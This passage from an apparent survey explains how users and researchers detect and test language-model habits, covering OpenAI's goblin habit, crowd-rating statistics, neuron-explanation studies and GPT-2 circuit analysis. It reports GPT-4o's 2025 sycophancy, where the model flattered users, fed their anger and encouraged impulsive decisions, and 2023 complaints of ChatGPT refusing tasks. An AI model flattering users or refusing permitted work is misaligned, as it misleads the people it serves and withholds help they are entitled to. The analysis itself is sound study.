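OpenAI applied that score only to the nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. According to OpenAI, the habit spread as the model trained, and some of the model's own goblin-filled responses then became examples for further training. OpenAI found many such responses in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs, however, were relevant. A program that counted every animal would have included them in the habit, so someone had to check how the model was using each word.

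In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the personality, and mentions of creatures became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the faulty score and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins even more often. For Codex, its programming assistant, OpenAI added a written instruction not to mention them unless they were clearly relevant. According to Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026), people noticed this instruction the day before OpenAI explained it.

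This is the best-supported cause of any habit described here, although only OpenAI could check it. Users could have learned a lot on their own by asking each personality the same questions and counting how often it mentioned goblins, but they couldn't have found the score because the training records are private.

### Flattery that the tests missed

Some habits, unlike the use of "goblin", have no particular word to search for. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

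OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the release, automatic tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small number of users given the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

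The testers were experienced staff, so this case doesn't show non-specialists outperforming experts. Some testers were worried about tone and style, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's tests before release measured it. After the release, OpenAI relied on early usage and on internal signals that included user feedback, but its account doesn't distinguish users' contributions from staff observations.

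Willison (2025) thought the biggest error was to trust the automatic tests and the user trial over the testers' impressions. OpenAI largely agreed, and promised to let such impressions block a release in future. The error is easier to see in hindsight. Testers may also have felt that earlier updates were slightly off when nothing was wrong, and without knowing how often that happened, we can't tell how much a vague feeling should count.

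Counting would have helped to test the feeling that the model was flattering users. For example, a tester could write 100 bad business plans and present each one twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model praises 70 of them in the first case and 20 in the second, it is flattering the user. The plans are the same both times, so topic and length match.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had been holding sycophancy back.

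So ordinary users probably helped cause the problem as well as reveal it. Someone may well click thumbs-up after one compliment but might feel uneasy after a week of them. A project that studies habits through public reports needs to ask people about a week of use, because ratings of individual answers can be misleading.

### Asking users to look for bias

Algorithm auditors, usually experts, study a system from outside by giving it many inputs and drawing conclusions from its outputs. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) defines "everyday algorithm auditing" as users detecting, making sense of and investigating a system's harmful behaviour during normal use. Drawing on several real cases, it argues that users can find problems that centrally organised audits miss, whether or not they know how the system works. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm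 Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) adds that users in these cases came together on their own, suggested possible biases and tested them. Both works concern algorithms in general, not only language models.

Someone in a group that a system treats badly may notice the problem the first time it happens, while an auditor from outside the group might never think to check for it. But the well-known cases are those where users were right, so they can't show how often users' suspicions are correct.

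*Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Bias-a-thon" held at an American university over three weeks in autumn 2023, and the researchers retested what people submitted. Any student or member of staff could enter by submitting a prompt that produced a biased response, a screenshot of the response and an explanation of the bias. Votes from other participants and a panel of experts decided the winners, and the top four prizes ranged from $250 to $1,000. The competition drew 52 people and 75 valid prompts.

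A screenshot shows only one response, and a model may answer differently the next time. Guo and colleagues therefore rewrote the entries in a form that a program could score and ran them on several model families, including Llama, Gemma and Gemini. They ran each prompt at ten temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses tokens. They left out nine entries, mostly for low quality, and kept 66.

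They turned 35 of the 66 into a choice between two options. One participant had submitted "The doctor yelled at the nurse because he was late" and asked who was late. The model's answer was the doctor, and the participant concluded that the model assumed doctors are men. In the retest, the models chose between the nurse and the doctor, with the order of the options shuffled, and the score measured how lopsided their choices were.

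The other 31 asked the model to write something. For instance, one participant requested a scene in which a colleague harasses an engineer, and the model named the engineer Alex Thompson and the harasser Chris. The researchers generated new stories from the same prompt and had a language model judge whether each one assumed the engineer was male.

Over 80 percent of the submitted prompts gave reproducible results, which Guo and colleagues sorted into eight categories of bias. That is a high rate for people who mostly had little technical background, though in a university setting some entrants may have known more than the general public. The prizes probably also raised the rate by giving participants a reason to submit only their most convincing prompt.

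Reproducing a response doesn't prove that the participant's explanation is correct. In the sentence about the doctor, "he" could refer to either person, and a model might choose the doctor because the doctor is the grammatical subject. Changing "he" to "she" would help to separate this explanation from one based on gender. Gender matters if the model then chooses the nurse, but grammar may be enough to explain the answer if it still chooses the doctor. Alex and Chris can also be women's names, so the judge's verdict on the engineer might depend on an assumption that they are men's.

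The participants didn't all mean the same thing by bias. In interviews with nine of them, most spoke of groups that were missing or under-represented, and others of stereotypes. One, who called it an unjustified preference, had asked a model whether to hire a data science student or a language model for a data analysis job, and it chose the language model. Guo and colleagues left the definition open because they wanted to know what the public considers biased. An expert testing only for bias about gender, race and religion would probably not have asked that hiring question.

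### What people don't report

People noticed "delve" because it is an unusual word, and goblins were easy to spot for the same reason. The increase in "these" affected far more abstracts, but readers have no reason to stop at such a common word. User reports are therefore a poor guide to which habits are most common or most important.

Which habits stand out also depends on the reader. Willison mentions that Nigerians on Twitter took offence when the investor Paul Graham called "delve" a sign of bad writing, because it is a normal word in their formal English. Juzek and Ward observe that most of the complaints and research came from richer countries. Their own experiments covered only English. In the competition, 77 percent of the entries used ChatGPT, and all participants belonged to one American university. These channels are therefore unlikely to reveal a model's annoying habits in a language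 such as Tamil.

A habit can become harder to measure after people start talking about it. In Juzek and Ward's 2024 experiment, participants seemed to grow suspicious of abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Holzwarth and colleagues note that some authors now avoid words that people associate with models. If enough of them delete "delve", it will become rarer in published papers even if models use it as much as ever.

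Some habits are invisible to any one person. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but each of them normally sees only their own conversations. Suppose a model gives less detailed medical advice to people who make spelling mistakes. Someone who always makes them would never see the more detailed answers other people get, so they couldn't notice the difference.

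## Pooling many judgments into one answer

People who each see a small part of what a model does can learn more by pooling their observations, but someone has to decide what to do when they disagree. Volunteers often disagree because one of them clicked the wrong picture, stopped concentrating after forty snippets, or didn't know what a ground beetle looks like. Any single answer might be one of these mistakes, so projects usually ask several people the same question.

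### How much repetition helps

Suppose three people look at a photograph and say whether it contains a beetle. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. With five people, this rises to 94.2 percent.

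Voting helps only on questions that people usually get right. If a photograph is so confusing that each person has a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of three will be right 35 percent of the time, and a majority of five 32 percent.

Voting also fails when people share their mistakes. Suppose one photograph in five shows a cockroach that everyone takes for a beetle, and nobody makes any other mistakes. Each person is still right 80 percent of the time, and so is the majority, however many people vote. Real projects probably have both shared and independent mistakes. In the last column of this table, everyone gets the same one photograph in ten wrong, and people make just enough independent mistakes on the rest to be right 80 percent of the time overall.

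| Number of people | Majority right if all mistakes are independent | Majority right if one photograph in ten fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90.0% |

Extra votes didn't remove the Galaxy Zoo volunteers' bias toward anticlockwise spirals, because the volunteers shared it. People describing neurons can easily share a mistake too, since they usually all see the same examples. If a neuron responds to rivers, but its nine strongest snippets all happen to mention boats, ten volunteers may well agree on "boats". Showing each volunteer a different selection of snippets would turn some of these shared mistakes into disagreements, which a researcher can at least see.

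When people mark a position instead of answering yes or no, pooling means averaging. In the Beta Catchers project, volunteers mark lesions related to Alzheimer's disease on microscope images of brain tissue. *Embedding human judgment in crowd aggregation* (Michelucci, Onac and colleagues, 2025) reports that the variation between crowds shrank roughly with the square root of their size, as expected for independent errors. A crowd therefore had to be about four times as large to halve the variation. In a pilot study, it took 30 volunteers per image to match experts.

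Michelucci and colleagues attribute much of this to the program that combined the marks. It merged nearby marks without analysing the tissue, so it could merge two small neighbouring lesions or count a large one twice. They propose letting the program handle the clear cases and asking volunteers whether each remaining pair of marks shows the same lesion, which takes about six seconds. They project that 10 volunteers per image would then be enough, but they haven't tested this yet.

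Written descriptions of neurons raise a similar problem. A program that compares words might separate "rivers" from "waterways" and merge "river bank" with "bank loans". A volunteer could correct these mistakes in a few seconds too.

### Giving some people more weight

A majority vote counts careful and careless people equally. Giving careful people more weight would be better, but researchers often don't know who is careful or which answers are right. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating both at once. It starts by treating the majority answers as correct. From these it calculates how often each person says yes when the answer is yes, and no when the answer is no. It then uses these rates to calculate new probabilities for the answers, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

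The method needs both rates because people make different kinds of mistakes. Someone who clicks on anything with six legs will find nearly every beetle but also click on many other insects, so their "no" is strong evidence and their "yes" is weak.

One good rater can outweigh several poor ones. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that each person is as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no. A person who is right 95 percent of the time has odds of 19 to 1. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time has odds of 7 to 3. If three such people agree, their combined odds are (7/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 12.7 to 1. If those three say yes and the better rater says no, the answer is more likely to be no, by about 3 to 2.

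The method needs many answers from each person, but many volunteers stay for only a few minutes. It also estimates each person's reliability mainly from how often they agree with others. If most people mistake cockroaches for beetles, the one entomologist in the group will look unreliable, and the method will give their answers less weight.

Questions with known answers avoid this, because the researcher compares each person's answers with the truth rather than with the crowd's answers. They are easy to make for the prediction tasks described earlier. But a short test is imprecise. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10 on questions with two options, someone who guesses will pass about 5 percent of the time, while someone who is right 80 percent of the time will fail about a third of the time. The researcher can lengthen the test, or weight each person's answers by their score rather than exclude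 those who fail.

### Starting from a machine's guess

Voting also doesn't account for how likely each answer was beforehand, which matters especially when what people are looking for is rare. Suppose 50 of 50,000 photographs contain a ground beetle, and people are wrong about any photograph 23 percent of the time, the error rate that *Beyond Top Activations* reports for workers on Mechanical Turk. A majority of three will be wrong about 13 percent of the time. Majority votes will identify about 43 of the 50 photographs with beetles, but will also wrongly label about 6,700 others as containing one.

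Bayesian pooling starts with a probability that the photograph contains a beetle and updates it with each vote. If people are wrong 23 percent of the time, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.35, and a "no" divides them by the same number. *Beyond Top Activations* tests two starting probabilities: 5 percent for every picture, and an estimate from SigLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. In this table, SigLIP's estimate is 60 percent.

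| "Yes" votes out of three | Majority vote | Probability, starting from 5% | Probability, starting from a guess of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.1% | 4% |
| 1 | No | 1.5% | 31% |
| 2 | Yes | 15% | 83% |
| 3 | Yes | 66% | 98% |

With a starting point of 5 percent, two votes out of three still leave the picture much more likely to contain no beetle.

The calculation assumes that people make mistakes equally often on every picture. This can't be quite right, because people are more likely to mistake a cockroach for a beetle than a teapot for one. The researchers also let the error rate vary between pictures, but *Beyond Top Activations* reports that this gave slightly worse results. They suspect that even nine ratings per picture were too few to estimate a separate rate for each.

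### Checking an explanation beyond the strongest examples

The purpose of *Beyond Top Activations* was to measure how well explanations describe neurons in networks that classify photographs. Oikarinen and Weng had noted in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) that people usually judge an explanation against only the few pictures that activate a neuron most. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the first version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that this method measures only recall, which here means the share of strongly activating pictures that fit the explanation.

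As with the scoring in Neuronpedia, a label that is too broad can do well on this measure, and so can one that is too narrow. For example, if a neuron responds most strongly to ibex and a little less to other goats, the label "ibex" fits all the top pictures but leaves out the other goats.

The researchers therefore estimated the correlation, across the whole collection, between a neuron's activation on each picture and whether the picture contains what the explanation names. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pictures contain animals, 10 of those show ibex, and a neuron responds equally to those 10 and to nothing else. The explanation "ibex" then has a correlation of 1, and "animal" has a correlation of about 0.12. To calculate the correlation exactly, people would have to look at all 50,000 pictures, which would cost about $600 per explanation, as mentioned earlier. A random sample is cheaper but will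 often miss anything rare. If 50 of the 50,000 pictures contain ground beetles, a random sample of 180 has about an 84 percent chance of including none of them.

The researchers solved this by favoring the pictures that probably contribute most to the correlation. A correlation is an average over all the pictures, and a picture contributes a lot to it if it activates the neuron strongly and contains the thing named. The researchers knew the activations and used SigLIP to guess the contents. They made each picture's chance of selection proportional to its expected contribution, mixed with a 20 percent share of purely random selection in case SigLIP was wrong. On its own, this would overstate how common beetles are, so they weighted each picture in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A picture ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts a tenth as much.

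*Beyond Top Activations* reports that this reduced the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 13, and that Bayesian pooling reduced the number of ratings per picture by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the cost of a study of 1,000 explanations to $2,160, from about $90,000 with random samples and majority votes. Labelling every picture would cost $600 per explanation, or $600,000 in total.

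Workers saw an explanation and selected the pictures that fitted it from a set of 15. Each task took about 15 seconds and paid $0.05, or about $12 an hour, plus a cent in fees to Mechanical Turk. Three people rated each of 180 pictures per explanation, for a total of nine minutes of work per explanation. A volunteer project could check 1,000 explanations with about 150 hours of work if its volunteers were as fast and accurate as the paid workers.

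The estimates are still rough. In a trial where the researchers knew the correct labels, this number of ratings gave an average error of about 20 percent when SigLIP's guesses were the starting point. If the true correlation is 0.20, the estimate might well be 0.16 or 0.24. This accuracy is enough to compare methods over 100 neurons, but often not enough to choose between two explanations of one neuron.

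The savings also depend on SigLIP recognising the thing named. Where SigLIP almost always recognised it, choosing pictures this way reduced the error from 68 percent to 9 percent. Where SigLIP did little better than chance, the error was about 27 percent either way. So the method saves the least on concepts that machines don't recognise, although researchers may need people most for these.

### What the wider check changed

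The study compared five automatic ways of explaining neurons, on 100 neurons from each of two networks. One was Describe-and-Dissect, in which a language model summarises captions of the pictures that activate a neuron most. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) had reported that its explanations were chosen as the best for a neuron more than twice as often as those of its strongest competitor. CLIP-Dissect, an older and simpler method, was one of the competitors. But when people in the study rated pictures from the whole range, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.10 and CLIP-Dissect 0.15.

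Oikarinen and colleagues think that methods which focus on the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly produce explanations that are too specific, and that language models sometimes produce poor explanations. But the two studies didn't test exactly the same thing. The later one used a different language model in Describe-and-Dissect and tested only neurons late in the networks, while Bai and colleagues had emphasised the method's advantage on neurons in the middle.

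A method called Linear Explanations came first, with an average score of 0.21, but its margin depends heavily on how the researchers pooled the ratings. On one network, it scored 0.245 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.157 when pooling started from SigLIP's guesses. When every picture started from a probability of 5 percent, the scores were 0.102 and 0.093, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Linear Explanations also used SigLIP's labels to find its explanations, so some of its lead may come from using the same model to find explanations and to pool the ratings. The researchers got similar results with a newer version of SigLIP, but the two versions probably share many mistakes.

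Starting from a machine's guess reduces the number of human ratings needed, but it also makes the final answer less independent of the machine. How much to rely on the guess depends partly on how many ratings the budget allows. In the researchers' trial, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation pooled without its help. Combining the two worked best between 100 and 1,000 ratings per explanation, and human ratings alone worked best above that.

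### How good the ratings were

The workers in *Beyond Top Activations* were in the United States and had completed over 10,000 approved tasks, with approval rates above 98 percent, but they were still wrong about 23 percent of the time. This isn't very surprising at one second per picture. The instructions in the first version told workers to look up "ground beetle" if they didn't know what it meant, but a search would have taken longer than the whole task. The researchers also warn that non-experts' ratings may favour simple explanations over ones that require specialist knowledge.

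Simple agreement between raters would make such data look better than it is. If two people each pick 10 percent of the pictures at random, they will agree on about 82 percent of them, mostly because neither picked them. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a kappa of 0.40 for workers in the trial, and 0.27 and 0.19 for the two networks in the main study. Three of the researchers also rated pictures from the trial and reached 0.77. They presumably took more care, but they had also designed the task and may have discussed what counted as a match.

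### Workers who ask a chatbot

Questions with known answers catch many careless workers. Workers who paste the question into a chatbot are harder to catch, because the chatbot will probably get those questions right. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The study was small and chatbots were new, so the share today could be quite different.

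Whether people use a chatbot probably also depends on the task. A chatbot is little help to someone who spends a second on each picture. Describing what nine snippets have in common is much more like writing a summary, and a chatbot can do it instantly. Volunteers may be less tempted because they aren't paid, but a leaderboard could tempt them too.

One effect is that people's mistakes are no longer independent. If 40 percent of workers use the same chatbot, about 35 percent of groups of three will include at least two people who used it. In those groups, the majority answer is the chatbot's, even though the researcher paid three people for their own judgments.

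Volunteers who answer with a chatbot's help are a problem in any field, but a worse one when researchers are studying language models. A chatbot's mistakes in classifying galaxies have nothing to do with how galaxies formed. But if people are asked to check an explanation that GPT-4 wrote, and they ask GPT-4, the model is rating its own explanation, which may score well because the same error affected both the explanation and the rating. If players in the Neuronpedia game had pasted the snippets into a chatbot, the comparison between people and GPT-4 would have been partly a comparison between two sets of machine answers. Similarly, in a study of verbal habits, if volunteers use a model to make machine-written text sound more human, their edits will contain some of the habits the study is trying to find.

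### When disagreement is a finding

Sometimes there is more than one right answer, but pooling methods treat disagreement as noise around a single one. *Beyond Top Activations* gives the example of a neuron that responds to both trains and invertebrates. Suppose 20 volunteers each see a different sample of the pictures that activate it most strongly, and 11 write "trains" while 9 write "insects and crabs". A majority vote would record "trains" and discard the other nine volunteers' correct observation. The split is good evidence that the neuron is polysemantic, so the project should keep both descriptions and the number of people who gave each.

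The fault can also lie in the question. One of the automatic methods sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity" as its explanation, and nobody can sensibly pick out the pictures that contain undetermined selectivity. Another explanation was "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", which leaves people to decide for themselves whether a green frog counts. Agreement was lower in the main study than in the trial, which used clear names of things such as animals, and the researchers attribute some of the disagreement to ambiguity and poor explanations. (Kappa also depends on how many pictures fit, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable.)

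Researchers can often tell these cases apart by showing some people the same pictures again a week later. People who change their answers were probably guessing or not paying attention, and more ratings will help. If people repeat their own answers but still disagree with each other, they have probably understood the question differently, and more ratings will only measure how common each interpretation is. Researchers then need to rewrite the question, for instance by saying whether frogs count.

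## How researchers test a reported pattern

Even when many volunteers agree on a pattern, someone still has to test it on the model itself. The checks range from rerunning a prompt to editing the model's activations. It makes sense to do the easier checks first, because a report that fails them doesn't need the harder ones.

### What a researcher can claim after each check

In a hypothetical case, a volunteer asks a chatbot for a leek soup recipe and finds lemon juice in it. The volunteer remembers an earlier soup with lemon and reports that the chatbot "puts lemon in every soup".

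One answer may be a fluke, and the easiest way to check is to repeat the prompt. Suppose the researcher asks for leek soup in 20 new conversations and gets a recipe with lemon in 14 of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 46 to 88 percent. The six recipes without lemon disprove "every soup," but the researcher can claim that the model often puts lemon in leek soup. If none of the 20 recipes had lemon, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent, so the volunteer might have seen a real but uncommon answer.

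Repeating a prompt adds no information if the software always picks the most probable token, because the answer will be the same every time. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) confirmed this for six models in *The Date You Didn't Set*, as long as nothing else changed. But something else often changes without the user knowing. Many models receive hidden text, called the system prompt, before the user's message, and the software may write today's date into it. Zahran and colleagues changed only this date, using real dates from 2024 to 2026, and asked the models questions whose answers didn't depend on it. Between two such dates, a median of 6.6 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 percent.

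The models' total scores hardly changed, because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. So if one answer changes overnight, the company hasn't necessarily changed the model, and a rate over many answers is better evidence than a single answer.

Next, the researcher lists 50 soups that the volunteer never tried, then asks the model for a recipe for each and finds lemon in 30 of them. The claim can now cover soups in general, or at least the kinds on the list.

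Researchers search for counterexamples to find the limits of the rule. They can check whether the model puts lemon in a chowder, where it might curdle the milk, and whether it also puts lemon in stews, roast chicken and cakes. If the stews and the chicken have as much lemon as the soups, the volunteer's rule was true but too narrow, and the claim should be about savoury dishes.

The researcher should also ask whether something simpler would explain the result. If 28 of 50 published recipes for the same soups contain lemon, the model is probably writing normal recipes. When two rules predict the same word, the researcher can look for prompts on which they disagree. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This fits Redwood's rule that the model fills in the name that has appeared only once, but it also fits the simpler rule that the model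 repeats the first name. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary" instead, the simpler rule predicts "John", while Redwood's rule still predicts "Mary".

Researchers can test another model to see how widely the claim applies. If a second company's model also mentions lemon often, the cause is probably something the two models share, such as web recipes in their training data. If it doesn't, that result doesn't refute the claim about the first model.

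The same model can behave differently from day to day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study that put the same questions to chat models every day. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 rather than January. Its comments averaged 82.5 characters on those days and 71.0 on the days when it gave January. On 22 September, between those days, it returned to its usual answers. Users could have noticed the change only by asking the model about itself. Someone who saw a pattern on the 21st and tested it again on the 22nd might have concluded that it wasn't real.

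All these checks describe behaviour. To make a claim about its cause, a researcher has to intervene inside the model, which requires technical skill and access to the activations. Suppose the researcher finds a feature that is active on the word "lemon" and in the lines just before it. If setting the feature to zero reduces the number of soups with lemon from 30 out of 50 to 5, and the recipes are otherwise normal, the researcher can claim that the feature is part of the cause. If the recipes turned into nonsense, the missing lemon would be very weak evidence.

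### How many of the surviving reports are real

A report that passes a good test can still easily be false. Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 describe real patterns, and its test passes 80 percent of the real ones and 5 percent of the false ones. Then 40 real reports and about 48 false ones would pass. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for reports about language models.

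| | Real patterns | False patterns | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one test | 40 | about 48 | 46% |
| After a second, independent test | 32 | about 2 | 93% |

More than half of the reports that pass one test are false, even though the test passes only one false report in twenty. This happens because so many of the original reports are false that even a twentieth of them outnumbers the real ones.

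The second test helps this much only if it is independent, meaning that a false pattern that passed the first test is no more likely than any other false pattern to pass the second. If the researcher reuses the same prompts, a pattern that passed because of something odd in those prompts will probably pass again. If half of the 48 false patterns passed again, 24 would remain alongside the 32 real ones, and only 57 percent of the remaining patterns would be real.

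The two tests also reject 18 of the 50 real patterns. A project can probably accept this loss, since other people are likely to report a common pattern again. The expert time saved may matter more. If looking inside the model takes four hours per report, the 88 reports that pass one test would take about 350 hours, and the 34 that pass both would take under 140.

Better reports would help as much as a second test. If 500 of the 1,000 reported patterns were real, one test would leave 400 real patterns and 25 false ones, so 94 percent of the patterns that passed would be real. A project can improve its reports by asking people to repeat their prompt a few times before they submit a pattern.

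### Did GPT-4 take December off?

Late in 2023, people complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. CIO Dive reports that it was giving simplified answers and refusing some tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that any change was unintentional. Some users theorized that people write less and put off work in December, so a model trained on their writing might do the same when its system prompt gave a December date.

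Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested this on GPT-4 Turbo. According to his post, which Willison reproduced on his blog, Lynch repeatedly sent the same programming task with one of two system prompts. One said it was May and the other December, and he collected 477 answers for each. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, a difference of about 5 percent. If the month made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in four million such experiments.

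Lynch asked others to reproduce the result. TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* (2023) mentions one report of success. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, the researcher Ian Arawjo could not reproduce it and thought the difference was too small for users to notice. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes an attempt, possibly Arawjo's, with 80 answers for each month. The p-value was about 0.089, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

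That attempt was too small to refute Lynch. Based on his figures, individual answers typically varied by about 630 characters around the average. With that much variation, a replication with 80 answers per month would miss a true gap of 212 characters nearly half the time.

Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and could well be due to chance. The p-value makes chance unlikely for Lynch's own comparison, unless he had tried several others and posted the most striking. The bigger problem is that he compared only two months on one task. He had repeated a prompt many times but hadn't tried fresh inputs or ruled out simpler explanations. For example, any change to the date might change the answers a little, which would also produce a gap between May and December. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test all twelve months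 on many tasks and see whether the December answers were consistently the shortest.

Later work makes the simpler rule more plausible. When Zahran and colleagues changed the date, the length of an answer changed by an average of 5 to 27 percent, depending on the model. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models every date in 2024 and found that accuracy varied from day to day but had no consistent trend over the year. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. They also ran GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days in December 2025, and its score on one set of questions varied by up to 4 percent.

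These studies don't refute the December hypothesis, because they tested other models and the second measured accuracy, not length. The month can also affect some models' output. Zahran and colleagues found that January dates changed the output of one small Llama model five times as much as a typical date did. But if nearly any two dates can produce different answers, a difference between two of them is weak evidence that the winter holiday is the cause.

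The hypothesis also fits the original complaints poorly. Ximalaya Technology Team date the first reports of shorter code to just after 6 November, and Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* mentions refusals after Thanksgiving. A December date can't explain what happened in November, and an answer that is 5 percent shorter is very different from a refusal. Lynch had good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo wrote slightly shorter code on his task when its system prompt said December, but the rest of the hypothesis remains unproven.

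### A neuron that changed its meaning

New inputs can also mislead researchers if they all come from the same kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studied a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of activations. They looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer.

The sentences that activated the neuron most strongly had a different pattern in each dataset. Among questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, including one by Johnny Cash. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions might have concluded that the neuron responded to song titles,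 or to questions of that form.

Bolukbasi and colleagues made sets of the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing how the sentences had been chosen, and both found one for 80 percent of the neurons. For comparison, they looked at sets of ten randomly picked sentences. Both found a pattern in 14 percent of these sets, and only one did in another 38 percent, so at least one person found a pattern in about half of the random sets.

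For a third kind of set, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined the neurons with random weights. Each combination is like an invented neuron that there is no reason to expect training to produce. Both people found patterns for 82 percent of these combinations, about as often as for the real neurons. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that training produced a detector for it.

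Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two facts about BERT. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences that score highest on almost any combination are likely to resemble each other. Its activations also differ between the study's four text collections, so the highest-scoring sentences in each are often about different things. On average, a neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

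"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets. A volunteer who saw only the Quora questions could correctly report that neuron 221 responds strongly to questions about songs on Quora. Someone would have to check the text from Wikipedia and novels before claiming that the pattern holds beyond Quora. The study covers one model, and mostly its last layer, so it doesn't show how often sparse autoencoder (SAE) features have the same problem. But mixing sources is an easy precaution, because the researcher only has to choose different text.

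### From a rule about names to a circuit

Redwood's researchers put their rule about John and Mary through most of these checks and also looked inside the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* calls the task indirect object identification, because the missing name belongs to the person who receives the drink. The researchers first tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In 99.3 percent of them, the model gave a higher score to the name that had appeared once than to the repeated name.

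This figure depends on how the researchers counted correct answers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model on the same task. The later study probably counted an answer as right only if the correct name was more probable than every other token, not just the other name. GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of 49 percent, so it sometimes ranked other words higher.

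A circuit is the set of internal parts that together produce one behaviour. The researchers looked for the circuit among the model's 144 attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another. They made versions of the sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. For each head, they replaced its activations on the original sentence with those from such a version, and measured how much the correct name's score dropped relative to the other name's. They first looked for the heads that affect the output directly, then for the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

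The researchers identified 26 attention heads in seven groups. The main steps resemble how a person might solve the task. In the sentence about Mary and John, one group marks the second "John" as a repeat. Another group passes this on and steers a third, the Name Mover Heads, away from John. The Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

To check that the three Name Mover Heads performed the last step, the researchers switched them all off. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5 percent because eight other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, had taken over. So if switching off a component changes nothing, that doesn't prove the component was doing nothing. The PatchLens user whose patch had no effect might have run into such a backup.

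Because of this surprise, the researchers tested the whole circuit against three criteria. One criterion, faithfulness, is whether the circuit can do the task without the other attention heads. When they held every head outside the circuit at its average activation, the circuit's 26 heads kept 87 percent of the gap between the two names' scores.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses. In a house where either of two fuse boxes can power the lights, an explanation that includes only one box is faithful, because that box alone keeps the lights on. But it is incomplete, because switching that box off turns off the lights in the explanation but not in the house. To test for completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results were close when they chose the heads at random or one group at a time,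 but differed by up to 87 percent of the original gap when they searched for the most damaging choice. The circuit is therefore missing something that the researchers couldn't identify.

The researchers tested the circuit for minimality, meaning that every head in it is needed. For each head, they found a situation in which removing it changed the gap by at least 1 percent of its original size, although some heads contributed very little.

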